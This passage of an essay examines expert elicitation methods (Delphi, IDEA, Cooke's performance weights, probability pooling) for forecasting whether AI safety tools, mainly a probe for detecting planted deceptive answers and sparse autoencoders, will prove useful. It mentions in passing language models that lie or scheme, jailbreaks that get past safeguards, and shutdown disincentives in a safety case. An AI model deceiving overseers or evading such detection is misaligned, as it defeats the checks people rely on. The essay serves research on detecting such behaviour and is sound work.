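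Even with the appendix, the forecasts would come from the five authors who built the probe. All but the one who gave 0.02 may well have joined the project because they expected it to work.

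## The case for using a structured panel

A structured panel could offset some of authors' enthusiasm for their own methods. On this view, a paper should include a probability only if it describes the procedure the authors used to obtain it. Preferably, some of the people giving probabilities should not have helped build the method. Such a procedure is usually called structured expert elicitation. A coordinator asks everyone the same precise question, collects their answers separately, and combines them by a rule chosen beforehand.

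A structured panel might have helped with Anthropic's survey about Claude Opus 4.6, in which the company followed up only with the staff who gave high answers. Under most protocols, all sixteen respondents would have seen one another's answers and then answered again.

### Delphi and IDEA

Delphi is the oldest of the common procedures. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) traces it to work by Dalkey and Helmer published in 1963. The probe team could run it by email. A coordinator would send each author the question about the 80% mark, and each would reply privately with a probability and a reason. The coordinator would then send everyone a summary without names. The author who answered 0.60 would learn why someone else had answered 0.02, and could revise her answer. After one or more further rounds, the coordinator would combine the final answers.

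Delphi works with large groups, but people drop out. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) began with 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. If the 58 who left held different views from those who stayed, the final round misrepresents the original group.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", adds a discussion among the experts. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) explains how to run it for clinical trials of rare-disease treatments, which doctors must often plan with very little data.

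1. **Investigate.** Each expert reads a file of evidence and privately gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and their confidence (from 50% to 100%) that the truth lies between the first two.
2. **Discuss.** A facilitator shows everyone's answers without names and asks why they differ.
3. **Estimate.** Each expert privately answers the same questions again.
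4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second set of answers with a formula, such as a simple average.

The panel's discussion is meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) points out that panelists don't have to agree or change their first answers.

The four questions are about a quantity, so the probe team would estimate the detection rate itself. Suppose an author gives 40% as the lowest plausible rate, 85% as the highest and 65% as her best estimate, and is 80% confident that the true rate lies between the lowest and highest. Readers would learn more from these answers than from a probability of 0.15 alone, because they could see that she expects the probe to fall short of the threshold but still catch most of the lies.

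Much of Jiang and colleagues' advice concerns preparation. They recommend that two independent specialists check the questions for ambiguity, and that the team rehearse the session, register its plan publicly, and give priority to experts who aren't involved in the trial. Choosing experts by reputation may not help much, because earlier research found that publication records and years of experience predicted accuracy poorly. They suggest using 10 to 20 experts, and allow two weeks to four months for preparation and another two to six weeks for the elicitation.

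### How Cooke's classical model weights experts

A test might show who is good at giving probabilities, even if a CV doesn't. In the classical model, which Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, experts answer both the real questions and a set of test questions from their field. The analyst knows the answers to the test questions, or will soon, but the experts don't. Experts who do better on the test get more weight in the combined answer.

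For each question, an expert usually gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below the first, a 50% chance that it is below the second, and a 95% chance that it is below the third. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scoring. With N test questions, let pₖ be the share of true answers that should fall in bin k, and sₖ the share that did. The analyst calculates

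T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

which is zero if the shares match exactly and grows as they diverge. The calibration score C is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

The information score I rewards narrow ranges. If rₖ is the share of the question's whole range that lies in bin k, then I is the average over all questions of

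Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ).

An expert's weight is proportional to

C × I if C is at least a cut-off α, and 0 otherwise.

The analyst chooses the α that gives the combined forecast the best score on the test questions.

Suppose Dana and Eli each answer ten test questions about detection rates, which can be anywhere from 0% to 100%. On a typical question, Dana's three values are 40, 60 and 80, while Eli's are 55, 60 and 65. Two of the ten true answers fall outside Dana's ranges, one on each side, and the rest split evenly around her middle values. Four fall outside Eli's ranges, two on each side, and again the rest split evenly. Dana's T is

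20 × (0.1 ln 2 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.4 ln 0.889 + 0.1 ln 2) ≈ 0.89,

and Eli's is about 6.2. If all their ranges are as wide as in the typical question, and the cut-off is low enough to keep both of them, they score as follows.

| | Calibration C | Information I | C × I | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Eli | 0.10 | 1.76 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

Dana gets most of the weight, even though Eli's ranges are a quarter as wide as hers. If Dana's answers imply a 0.30 chance that the probe passes and Eli's imply 0.60, the weighted probability is 0.38, compared with 0.45 for a simple average.

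The weights can change abruptly. If Eli had missed one more answer on each side, his calibration score would have fallen from 0.10 to about 0.002 and his weight from 28% to less than 1%. Real experts' calibration scores differ even more. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 studies and found that the best expert's score was typically 890,000 times the worst expert's.

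### Whether the weights help on new questions

Supporters of Cooke's classical model have compared its performance weights with giving every expert equal weight. In an early set of 45 studies, performance weights scored higher in all but one. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the comparison favored performance weights, because the researchers judged both methods by the same score, and on the same test questions, that Cooke's model uses to set its weights.

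Robert Clemen raised the problem in 2008. He left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights without it, and checked the resulting forecast for that question. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that good for performance weights would still occur about one time in five.

Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of the test questions and scored the result on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. With ten questions, there are 45 splits, each using eight questions to set the weights and two to score the result. Performance weights won in 26 of 33 studies. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the comparison to 49 studies, and performance weights won in 42.

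These wins depend on how much one values narrow ranges. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on new questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Performance weights won overall because their ranges were narrower. Cooke and colleagues think the gain in information outweighs the loss of calibration, which is reasonable for an engineer who must design something to fit a range. Someone worried mainly about overconfidence might prefer equal weights.

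Cooke and colleagues also measured how far each method's middle estimate was from the truth. Averaging the experts' own middle estimates typically produced errors 1.65 times as large as using performance weights. The weights therefore reduced error by about 39% relative to that average, not the 65% that Cooke and colleagues report. The average's errors were also 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and combining those, and performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. Even that figure may be too high, because this comparison seems to reuse the questions used to set the weights.

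Critics also doubt that a short test can rank experts. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that it would take 1,546 judgements to detect a difference of 0.1 in calibration. Ten questions are enough to identify someone as badly overconfident as Eli might be, but not to choose between two fairly good experts. However, Cooke and colleagues have evidence that the differences between experts are real. When they randomly shuffled answers among each panel's members, the shuffled answers almost never produced gaps as large as those between the actual experts.

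A harder problem for AI safety is that test questions tend to resemble one another. Ten questions about probes on ten similar language models may all have surprising answers for the same reason, and a well-calibrated expert would then score very badly. In Calleo's simulations, the usual score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three real studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 related questions contained only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

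Weights are most useful when a panel includes unreliable members and nobody knows who they are. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's method to panels of language models and found that simple averages were competitive when every model was strong but became fragile once unreliable models joined. Human experts may often be unreliable too. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the individual experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

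### From one claim to a whole safety case

A panel can give sensible probabilities for each part of an argument and still leave readers with the wrong impression of the whole. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe. Its main claim rests on smaller claims, which rest on smaller ones still.

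Suppose the main claim is true only if ten smaller claims are all true, and a panel gives each a probability of 0.9. If the claims are independent, the product rule gives

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

The sum-of-doubts rule is more cautious. It adds up the probabilities that each claim is false and subtracts the total from 1:

1 − (10 × 0.1) = 0.

Zero is the lowest probability consistent with the panel's answers. It would be correct if exactly one of the ten claims were false and nobody knew which. The sum-of-doubts bound holds without independence, although Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both rules. If all ten claims are true or false together, the main claim has a probability of 0.9. The same ten answers are therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 0.9, depending on how the claims are related, which a panel doesn't report when it considers each claim separately.

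Barrett and colleagues tried both rules on a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The claim was that a developer would detect any new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. This required the developer to notice the attack within a day, revise its safety case within five days, and shut the model down within one more. They gave these steps illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8, and added four supporting assumptions. The product rule gave 0.2, and the sum-of-doubts rule gave less than zero, which they rounded up to 0. For 95% confidence in the claim, each of the seven components would need a probability of about 99.3%.

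They doubt that anyone could justify such high confidence in judgements about future events, and a complete safety case would have many more components. But they note that the steps aren't really independent, since the same team and budget might support all of them. An argument can also be structured so that more than one line of evidence supports the same claim. If two independent lines each had a 0.9 chance of establishing the claim on its own, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 0.99.

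The same arithmetic applies to a paper about one method. The probe's success depends on several conditions, and authors who are fairly confident of each may never have multiplied the probabilities. A panel should therefore estimate the probability of the final claim directly, as well as the probability of each condition, and look into any large difference between the direct estimate and the one calculated from the conditions.

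Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put numbers on confidence, but thought that trying to do so could improve a safety case. They were more positive about having outsiders look for flaws. Because a developer writing a safety case wants to show that its system is safe, Barrett and colleagues recommended appointing people to try to show that it isn't. They cited an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. If an outsider found a flaw like that in a probe paper, it would be much more useful than another probability.

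Barrett and colleagues also tested a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models. Fifty copies of GPT-4o-mini, playing roles such as economist or policy analyst, forecast 100 events over up to five rounds. Their forecasts were better calibrated than those on Metaculus, even though the human forecasters could use more recent information. The researchers then asked the panel about weaknesses in the cyberattack safety case. It gave a 67% chance that developers would have a disincentive to shut a model down. Repeated runs usually differed by only a few percentage points, so the result is reproducible, but fifty copies of one model can all make the same mistake in every run.

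### SaferAI's panels

DeepMind's *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) included outside forecasters' predictions of what language models would be able to do and how this would affect society. According to *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), the DeepMind paper measured the effect on society only indirectly, by the chance that AI would be among the public's top concerns in an opinion poll. A poll can settle a forecast clearly, but public concern may rise or fall without much change in the danger.

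Murray and colleagues' own study was a pilot for SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management. They used IDEA to ask how much a language model would help criminals create malware, given the hardest task it could solve on a cybersecurity benchmark. They told participants to assume a 25% chance of success without AI. Participants estimated a 30–35% chance with the models of the time and a 40–65% chance with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

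These figures come from very few people. SaferAI invited 20 experts, 11 accepted, and 7 answered every question. The researchers then excluded two who had misunderstood the questions. One participant lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion. Talking may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the others' answers may have influenced the participant.

The participants worked in two groups, which reached different conclusions from the same evidence. One thought that many criminals lack technical skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The other thought that real malware development is much messier than solving isolated puzzles, so the model would add little. Readers who saw only the overall average would not have known that the experts disagreed mainly about what the benchmark measured. The probe team disagrees in much the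 same way about planted lies.

A second SaferAI study shows how quickly the work grows. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, nine of whom took part. For a single type of attack, with ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert could face 50 sets of estimates, followed by a second round. The whole process took weeks or months. To cover all nine types of attack in the study, the researchers used simulated experts. Their probabilities were close to the human experts', but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often much lower. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures to make decisions yet.

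*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, by Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), draws on a workshop of 22 experts and compares the people and models that could sit on such panels. Specialists give the most valid answers, but few understand both their own field and how AI is developing. Good general forecasters are easier to find, but it is unclear whether they can judge very technical questions. Language models are cheap to use, but using them to assess the risks of similar models is circular, and they may share biases that nobody can check without real outcomes.

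Jackson and colleagues also suggest that people partly use expert elicitation to make up for weak evaluations. This may be the best reason for a small team not to set up a full panel. The probe authors could spend two months recruiting 15 specialists to guess whether their probe works on models trained to hide something, or they could train one such model and test the probe on it. A panel is a better use of time when no feasible experiment would answer the question, for instance because the relevant models don't exist yet.

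### What eight authors could keep

In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) suggest that few people use structured protocols because few examples show how to apply them with little time and money. A team of eight finishing a paper has little of either, but could still follow most of the IDEA protocol.

Before the authors see the final results, one of them would write the forecast question, including its resolution criterion, and someone outside the team would check it for ambiguity. Once the results are in, each author would privately send a coordinator their range, best estimate, probability and main reason. The coordinator should not be an author, especially not the senior one. The authors would then see the answers without names, discuss why they differ, and answer again in private. Jiang and colleagues found that 15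 minutes was generally enough to discuss two quantities, so this process would take each author perhaps an hour or two for a paper with one or two usefulness claims. The appendix would include the question, both rounds of answers and the reasons.

The team should leave out Cooke's weights. Jiang and colleagues say that good test questions are hard to find for rare diseases because so few quantities are known, and the same is true of a new method. With eight authors and perhaps five closely related test questions, the weights could depend mostly on luck.

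Outsiders are harder to do without, but the team could ask two or three researchers from other groups to read the draft and answer the same questions. SaferAI paid its pilot participants $200 each for a two-hour workshop. Peer reviewers could also answer the questions, since they have to read the paper anyway. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* proposes running peer review along the lines of IDEA.

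The appendix should report the outsiders' answers separately. Outsiders will know less than the authors about how the probe fails and what the team tried before it worked, but they have less reason to want it to succeed. If the authors average 0.6 and the outsiders 0.3, readers can't tell whether the authors are better informed or too hopeful. The reasons each group gives may help, especially if an outsider has noticed a problem that none of the authors mentioned.

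## Whether researchers can foresee which methods will be useful

If the probe's authors average 0.6 and the outsiders average 0.3, a reader needs to know whether either group can forecast such things. One test is to compare their forecasts with those of someone who knows only how often similar methods succeed. If 30% succeed, always forecasting 0.30 gives an average Brier score of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Taken at face value, the authors' probabilities help a reader who knows that base rate only if their average score is below 0.21.

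### Turning "useful" into a scorable claim

The probe team's forecast already names a task (catching planted deceptive answers), a class of models (a new family) and a deadline. It doesn't name a baseline, which is the method a developer would otherwise use, or a margin by which the probe must beat it. With those added, it might read:

> By 31 December 2027, on the next open-weight model family that Google releases, our probe will catch at least 10 percentage points more of the planted deceptive answers than a language model that reads only the text. Both will wrongly flag at most 1% of honest answers.

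Comparing the probe with a baseline can change whether it passes. If the probe catches 85% of the lies and the text reader catches 90%, the probe meets the team's old 80% threshold but fails the new comparison with the text reader, and a developer who already has a text reader gains little. If the probe catches 55% and the text reader 40%, the probe fails the old test but passes the new one. An author could therefore reasonably give the two claims very different probabilities.

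AI companies sometimes set goals in nearly this form. In February 2026, Anthropic set itself a deadline of January 1, 2027 to build an automated method for finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or beat everything that the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme could find together. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company had "moderate confidence" in reaching this goal and completed it in October. The goal had a task, a baseline and a date, but "moderate confidence" can't be scored. Anthropic also controlled how hard it worked on the goal and judged the result itself, so one success is weak evidence of how well it forecasts.

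The lies that matter most to a developer are ones that nobody planted, but a forecast of whether a probe will catch them may be impossible to score. A model that tells such lies may never appear, and if one does and the probe misses them, people may never learn that the model lied. Authors therefore have to forecast something they can score, such as the probe's success on planted lies, and guess how much that success matters.

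Suppose an author thinks the probe has a 0.4 chance of catching a real schemer if it passes the test on planted lies, and a 0.1 chance if it fails. If she gives 0.5 to passing the test, her probability for the benefit that matters is

0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25.

Once the test has been run, readers can use the result to score her 0.5, but not the 0.4 or the 0.1. A colleague could agree with her about the test and still replace the 0.4 with 0.05. The team should print these judgements too, but readers have less reason to trust them.

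### Experts' predictions of experiments

The most direct evidence on machine-learning results comes from *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025). They took pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked which had won on more of the paper's benchmarks. They gave 45 pairs to 25 researchers in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. The researchers spent about nine minutes on each pair, and most had published on the topic they were judging.

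The majority of each group of five experts picked the winner in 22 of 45 pairs (48.9%). Even when Wen and colleagues used the results to select the best expert on each topic, accuracy was only 60%. The 95% interval around 48.9% runs from roughly 35% to 63%, so the experts may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect.

The experts didn't agree much with each other either. An individual's answer matched the group's majority 75.1% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at a large conference. But each person's answer counts toward the majority, which inflates this figure. If five people answered by tossing coins, each would match the majority 68.75% of the time on average, only about six percentage points less than the experts.

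The results were partly predictable, though. Wen and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It picked the winner in 64.4% of the experts' 45 pairs and in 77% of the full set of 1,585. Its accuracy on unpublished ideas was 63.6%. The descriptions therefore contained clues that the experts missed or misread. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) also reports that fine-tuned models can do this kind of forecasting, but its experiments don't yet show that the forecasts help anyone choose better ideas.

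The experts had to choose one idea or the other, so we don't know how sure they were. A person who can't tell which idea will win can say so by writing 0.5, which earns a Brier score of 0.25. If she writes 0.8 for her favourite each time and is right half the time, she averages

0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34.

Researchers who are right half the time about which methods will be useful mislead readers only if they claim to know more than that. Printing a probability in the paper would at least let readers see how much an author claims to know.

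Social scientists have done better at predicting one another's results. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers forecast whether 103 published findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. About half did. Prediction markets among the researchers got 73% right, and average survey answers were also clearly correlated with the outcomes. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts how much effort people would put into a dull task under 15 different incentives. The experts' average forecast was close to the results, but experts with more citations or higher rank were no more accurate.

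Forecasting whether a study will replicate is easier than what the probe team wants to forecast. A replication closely copies the original experiment, and the forecaster can see the original sample size and p-value. The probe team is asking about models that don't exist yet. But its members have spent months with their method and have seen where it fails. Wen and colleagues' experts lacked that advantage, since nobody in that study forecast the results of their own project.

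### Agreement about safety proposals

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built a test of whether AI models can judge AI safety research proposals. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

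The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair, one researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and that researcher's preference counted as the correct answer. Baig and colleagues estimated that other researchers would agree with this answer 77% of the time, by sampling scores from the two who had not been in that person's discussion. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, matched it 60% of the time.

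Nobody carried out the proposals, so the 77% measures agreement, not accuracy. When two people disagree about which of two proposals would work better, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on 77% of pairs, their average accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 11.5% (if they are wrong whenever they agree) to 88.5% (if they are right whenever they agree). A belief that everyone in the field shares would raise agreement even if it were false.

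Low agreement is more informative, because it limits how accurate people can be. Before the discussions and the filtering, the researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, which caps their average accuracy at 76.5%. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which went from 53% to 49% across all levels of confidence. Agreement rose only among judgements in which the researcher felt strongly confident, from 59% to 68%, and those made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons after discussion. This is some reason to ask authors how sure they are, since researchers were more likely to agree on the judgements they felt sure of.

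Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. In 17% of cases somebody had misread the proposal, and in 9% somebody didn't know about relevant earlier work, both of which a conversation can fix. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. In 23%, they had different expectations about the world, for example about how well a technique would generalise. The probe team's disagreement was of this last kind, which an experiment could later settle.

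A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that the researchers had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and doubted that this was long enough to form a considered opinion. The probe authors would have had far longer. It is unclear how much the extra time would help, because people can misjudge even tools they use every day.

### Developers who thought they were faster

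The METR trial of AI coding tools that Cotra cited is a good example. In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Before the results were known, it collected forecasts from the developers and from experts in economics and machine learning. The table gives the change in task time when AI is allowed.

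| | Change in time |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast before the trial | −24% |
| Developers' own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

The 95% interval around the measured result ran from 2% slower to 39% slower, so every group got the direction wrong. The developers' second answer is the most worrying because experience didn't correct their overconfidence. They had just done the tasks, with and without AI, and still thought AI had saved them a fifth of their time. METR later cited its research on this problem when it questioned the survey of Anthropic's staff.

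The forecasts look more accurate when compared with METR's second experiment, which began in August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took part again, and they finished tasks in 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). That is fairly close to the 24% saving the original developers had forecast. For 47 new developers, the saving was 4% (from 15% less to 9% more).

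METR thinks the new figures probably understate the benefit, because developers were reluctant to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those in the study said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It concluded that developers were likely faster with AI by early 2026, but that its data were very weak evidence of how much faster. A test of a forecast about a safety method could have the same problem, because the people and tasks that would have shown the largest effect may have dropped out by the time someone runs it.

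In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, people estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR suspects the staff were thinking of its earlier finding that people overestimate these gains. If so, knowing about past errors made them more cautious, though we don't know whether it made them more accurate.

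### Sparse autoencoders

We can follow both the hopes for one safety method, the sparse autoencoder (SAE), and its results over several years. A language model turns its input text into long lists of numbers. An SAE is a second network that learns to rebuild each list by adding up a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers hoped that each pattern, or feature, would match something a person could name, such as a request for help with a crime. With a full dictionary, they might be able to read off which concepts a model was using.

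The main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team in 2024 were to scale SAEs to larger models and to study the basic science of SAEs. A year later, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from that team asked whether SAEs could do anything useful that other tools couldn't. They chose the task of detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks absent from the training data. The baseline was a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of probe.

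The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't even fit its training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues then moved SAE research down their list of priorities, though they said they wouldn't have done so on this result alone. Other groups had also found that SAEs did poorly against simple baselines.

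This result would have settled a claim such as "by March 2025, a classifier using about 20 SAE features will match a linear probe at spotting harmful requests under new jailbreaks". An author who had given it a probability of 0.8 would have scored 0.64, and one who had given it 0.4 would have scored 0.16. Smith and colleagues write that they were surprised, so at least some of them presumably expected SAEs to do better. But surprise reported afterwards can't be scored, and we can't tell from it who on the team was surprised or how much.

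Shortly before Anthropic released a major sparse autoencoder (SAE) paper in May 2024, the researcher Stephen Casper listed ten things it might contain and gave a probability for each. He gave 99% to experiments in which people look at what activates a feature and judge whether it makes sense. According to *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the betting site Manifold, the first three clearly happened in the paper and the others didn't. Traders then bet on whether at least eight would have happened somewhere within a year, for a model about as good as Claude Sonnet, and the answer was no.

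These forecasts could be scored, unlike most hopes about SAEs. But Casper was forecasting what another team's paper would contain. A 99% chance that Anthropic would run a certain kind of experiment does not indicate whether SAEs are useful, and anything the team achieved but left out of the paper would have counted as a failure.

Whether SAEs have been useful still depends on what "useful" means. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested them on a range of classification problems and found that simpler methods could do about as well, even at finding faults in datasets, the one task where Smith and colleagues had found SAEs helpful. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the two lead authors describe their results as "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months before. If they had published credences with the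 earlier post, readers could have seen how much those credences changed.

A claim that SAEs recover the concepts a model really uses would have done badly too, at least in an artificial test. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (ICML 2026) tested SAEs on data with known features. Three of the four leading kinds of SAE found only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. But a June 2026 contribution to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* still called SAEs "a valuable tool". Both can be right, since a prediction that SAEs would remain in some researchers' toolkits would have come true even though a prediction that they would beat linear probes at detecting harmful requests would have failed.

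Newer methods have also changed what SAEs would have to beat. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained models to translate internal activity into ordinary sentences, and used this to help audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers had misread the evidence that they needed to untangle a network before they could study it. The following month, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a model's own neurons could steer its behaviour about as well as trained methods. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to guess how good both SAEs and their alternatives would become.

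*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., December 2025) described a broader change of direction by DeepMind's team, away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems where it could measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic. That team had mainly tried to explain neural networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts. It now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

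The change of priorities in these announcements is a poor resolution criterion for forecasts about whether SAEs are useful, because a team can drop a method that works when something else becomes more urgent, or keep one that doesn't when it has nothing better. The reasons Lindsey gives have little to do with whether any one tool worked. Lindsey says that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems, and that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate real incidents of bad behaviour.

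### Whether authors overrate their own methods

Researchers tend to work on methods they believe in, which can make even honest authors very overconfident. Suppose a researcher considers ten methods, each with a true 0.30 chance of success. Her estimates are right on average but vary around the truth with a standard deviation of 0.15. If she works on the method with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.53 on average.

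The size of this effect in AI safety is an open question, and the cases here give mixed evidence. The developers in METR's trial overrated a tool they used every day. DeepMind's team fairly tested a method it had invested in heavily and reported the unfavorable result. Anthropic reached its red-teaming goal nearly three months early.

A shared record of forecasts could show whether researchers as a group can foresee which methods will be useful much sooner than it could for any one author. Suppose authors give their methods an average probability of 0.6 and only 40% of the claims come true. About 50 independent claims would give roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap that large. One conference could collect that many in a year, though it would need more if many of the claims concerned the same model family. If outsiders forecast the same claims, comparing their scores with the authors'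 would help show whether the authors' additional knowledge outweighs their optimism. The settled claims could also serve as test questions for Cooke's weights.

A record of authors' predictions would have to begin before the results are known and include projects that never become papers. Smith and colleagues posted their SAE results as informal notes because they didn't think they were a good fit for a paper. A record limited to published papers would have missed one of the clearest failed predictions in the field and made authors look better calibrated than they were.

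Somebody also has to run the tests. If only a method's supporters try it on a new model family, they will test the claims they expect to be confirmed and leave the others open. Each entry could name a tester outside the team in advance, and the conference could publish the number of untested claims alongside the scores.

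## Whether a combined probability is better than the individual ones

A record of settled claims would take years to build, and until one exists nobody can say which of the five probe authors to trust. One response is to combine their probabilities, since combined forecasts have repeatedly scored better than a typical member's in forecasting tournaments. But the result depends on the method used to combine them, and for the probe team it ranges from 0.19 to 0.40.

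### Four pooling rules

The mean adds up the n probabilities and divides by n:

p̄ = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

The median is the middle value when the probabilities are in order, or halfway between the two middle values if n is even.

The geometric mean of odds starts by turning each probability into odds, o = p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.02 is odds of 1 to 49, and 0.60 is odds of 3 to 2. The rule multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root, and turns the result back into a probability:

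O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), pooled probability = O / (1 + O).

This is the same as averaging the logarithms of the odds, or log-odds.

Extremizing pushes a pooled figure away from 50%. The usual method multiplies the average log-odds by a factor d greater than 1, which is the same as raising O to the power d:

extremized probability = Oᵈ / (1 + Oᵈ).

For the probe team, O is 0.388, which gives a probability of 0.28. With d = 1.5, O becomes 0.241 and the probability falls to 0.19. The table compares the four rules.

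| Rule | All five authors | Without the author at 0.02 | Brier score if the probe reaches 80% | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Median | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Extremized, d = 1.5 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.65 | 0.04 |

Without the author who answered 0.02, the rules give nearly the same result. Her answer causes most of the spread because an extreme answer affects some rules much more than others. If she had written 0.002, the mean would have fallen only from 0.364 to 0.360 and the median wouldn't have moved, but the geometric mean of odds would have dropped from 0.28 to 0.20. A developer who should install the probe if its chance of success is above 0.25 would then install it based on the mean but not the geometric mean, whereas with her original answer both are above 0.25.

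Whether a rule for combining probabilities should be very sensitive to one person's low number depends on why she gave it. The LessWrong post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that it usually shouldn't be, because one unreliable person can move an average of log-odds as far as she likes. A commenter replied with the example of a lottery. If nine people put the chance of winning at 1 in 100 million and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10, the mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket a bargain, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter pointed out that the tenth person is sometimes the only one who has looked up the answer, and that nobody can tell from the numbers alone when this has happened.

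The post also shows that averaging log-odds can give probabilities that don't add up to 100%. Suppose exactly one of three outcomes will happen, and three experts each give 50% to a different outcome and 25% to each of the other two. The geometric mean of odds then gives each outcome about 32.5%, for a total of about 97%, while the arithmetic mean of the probabilities gives each a third. The probe team could have this problem if it forecast whether the detection rate would be below 60%, between 60% and 80%, or above 80%.

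### Why the mean always beats the average score

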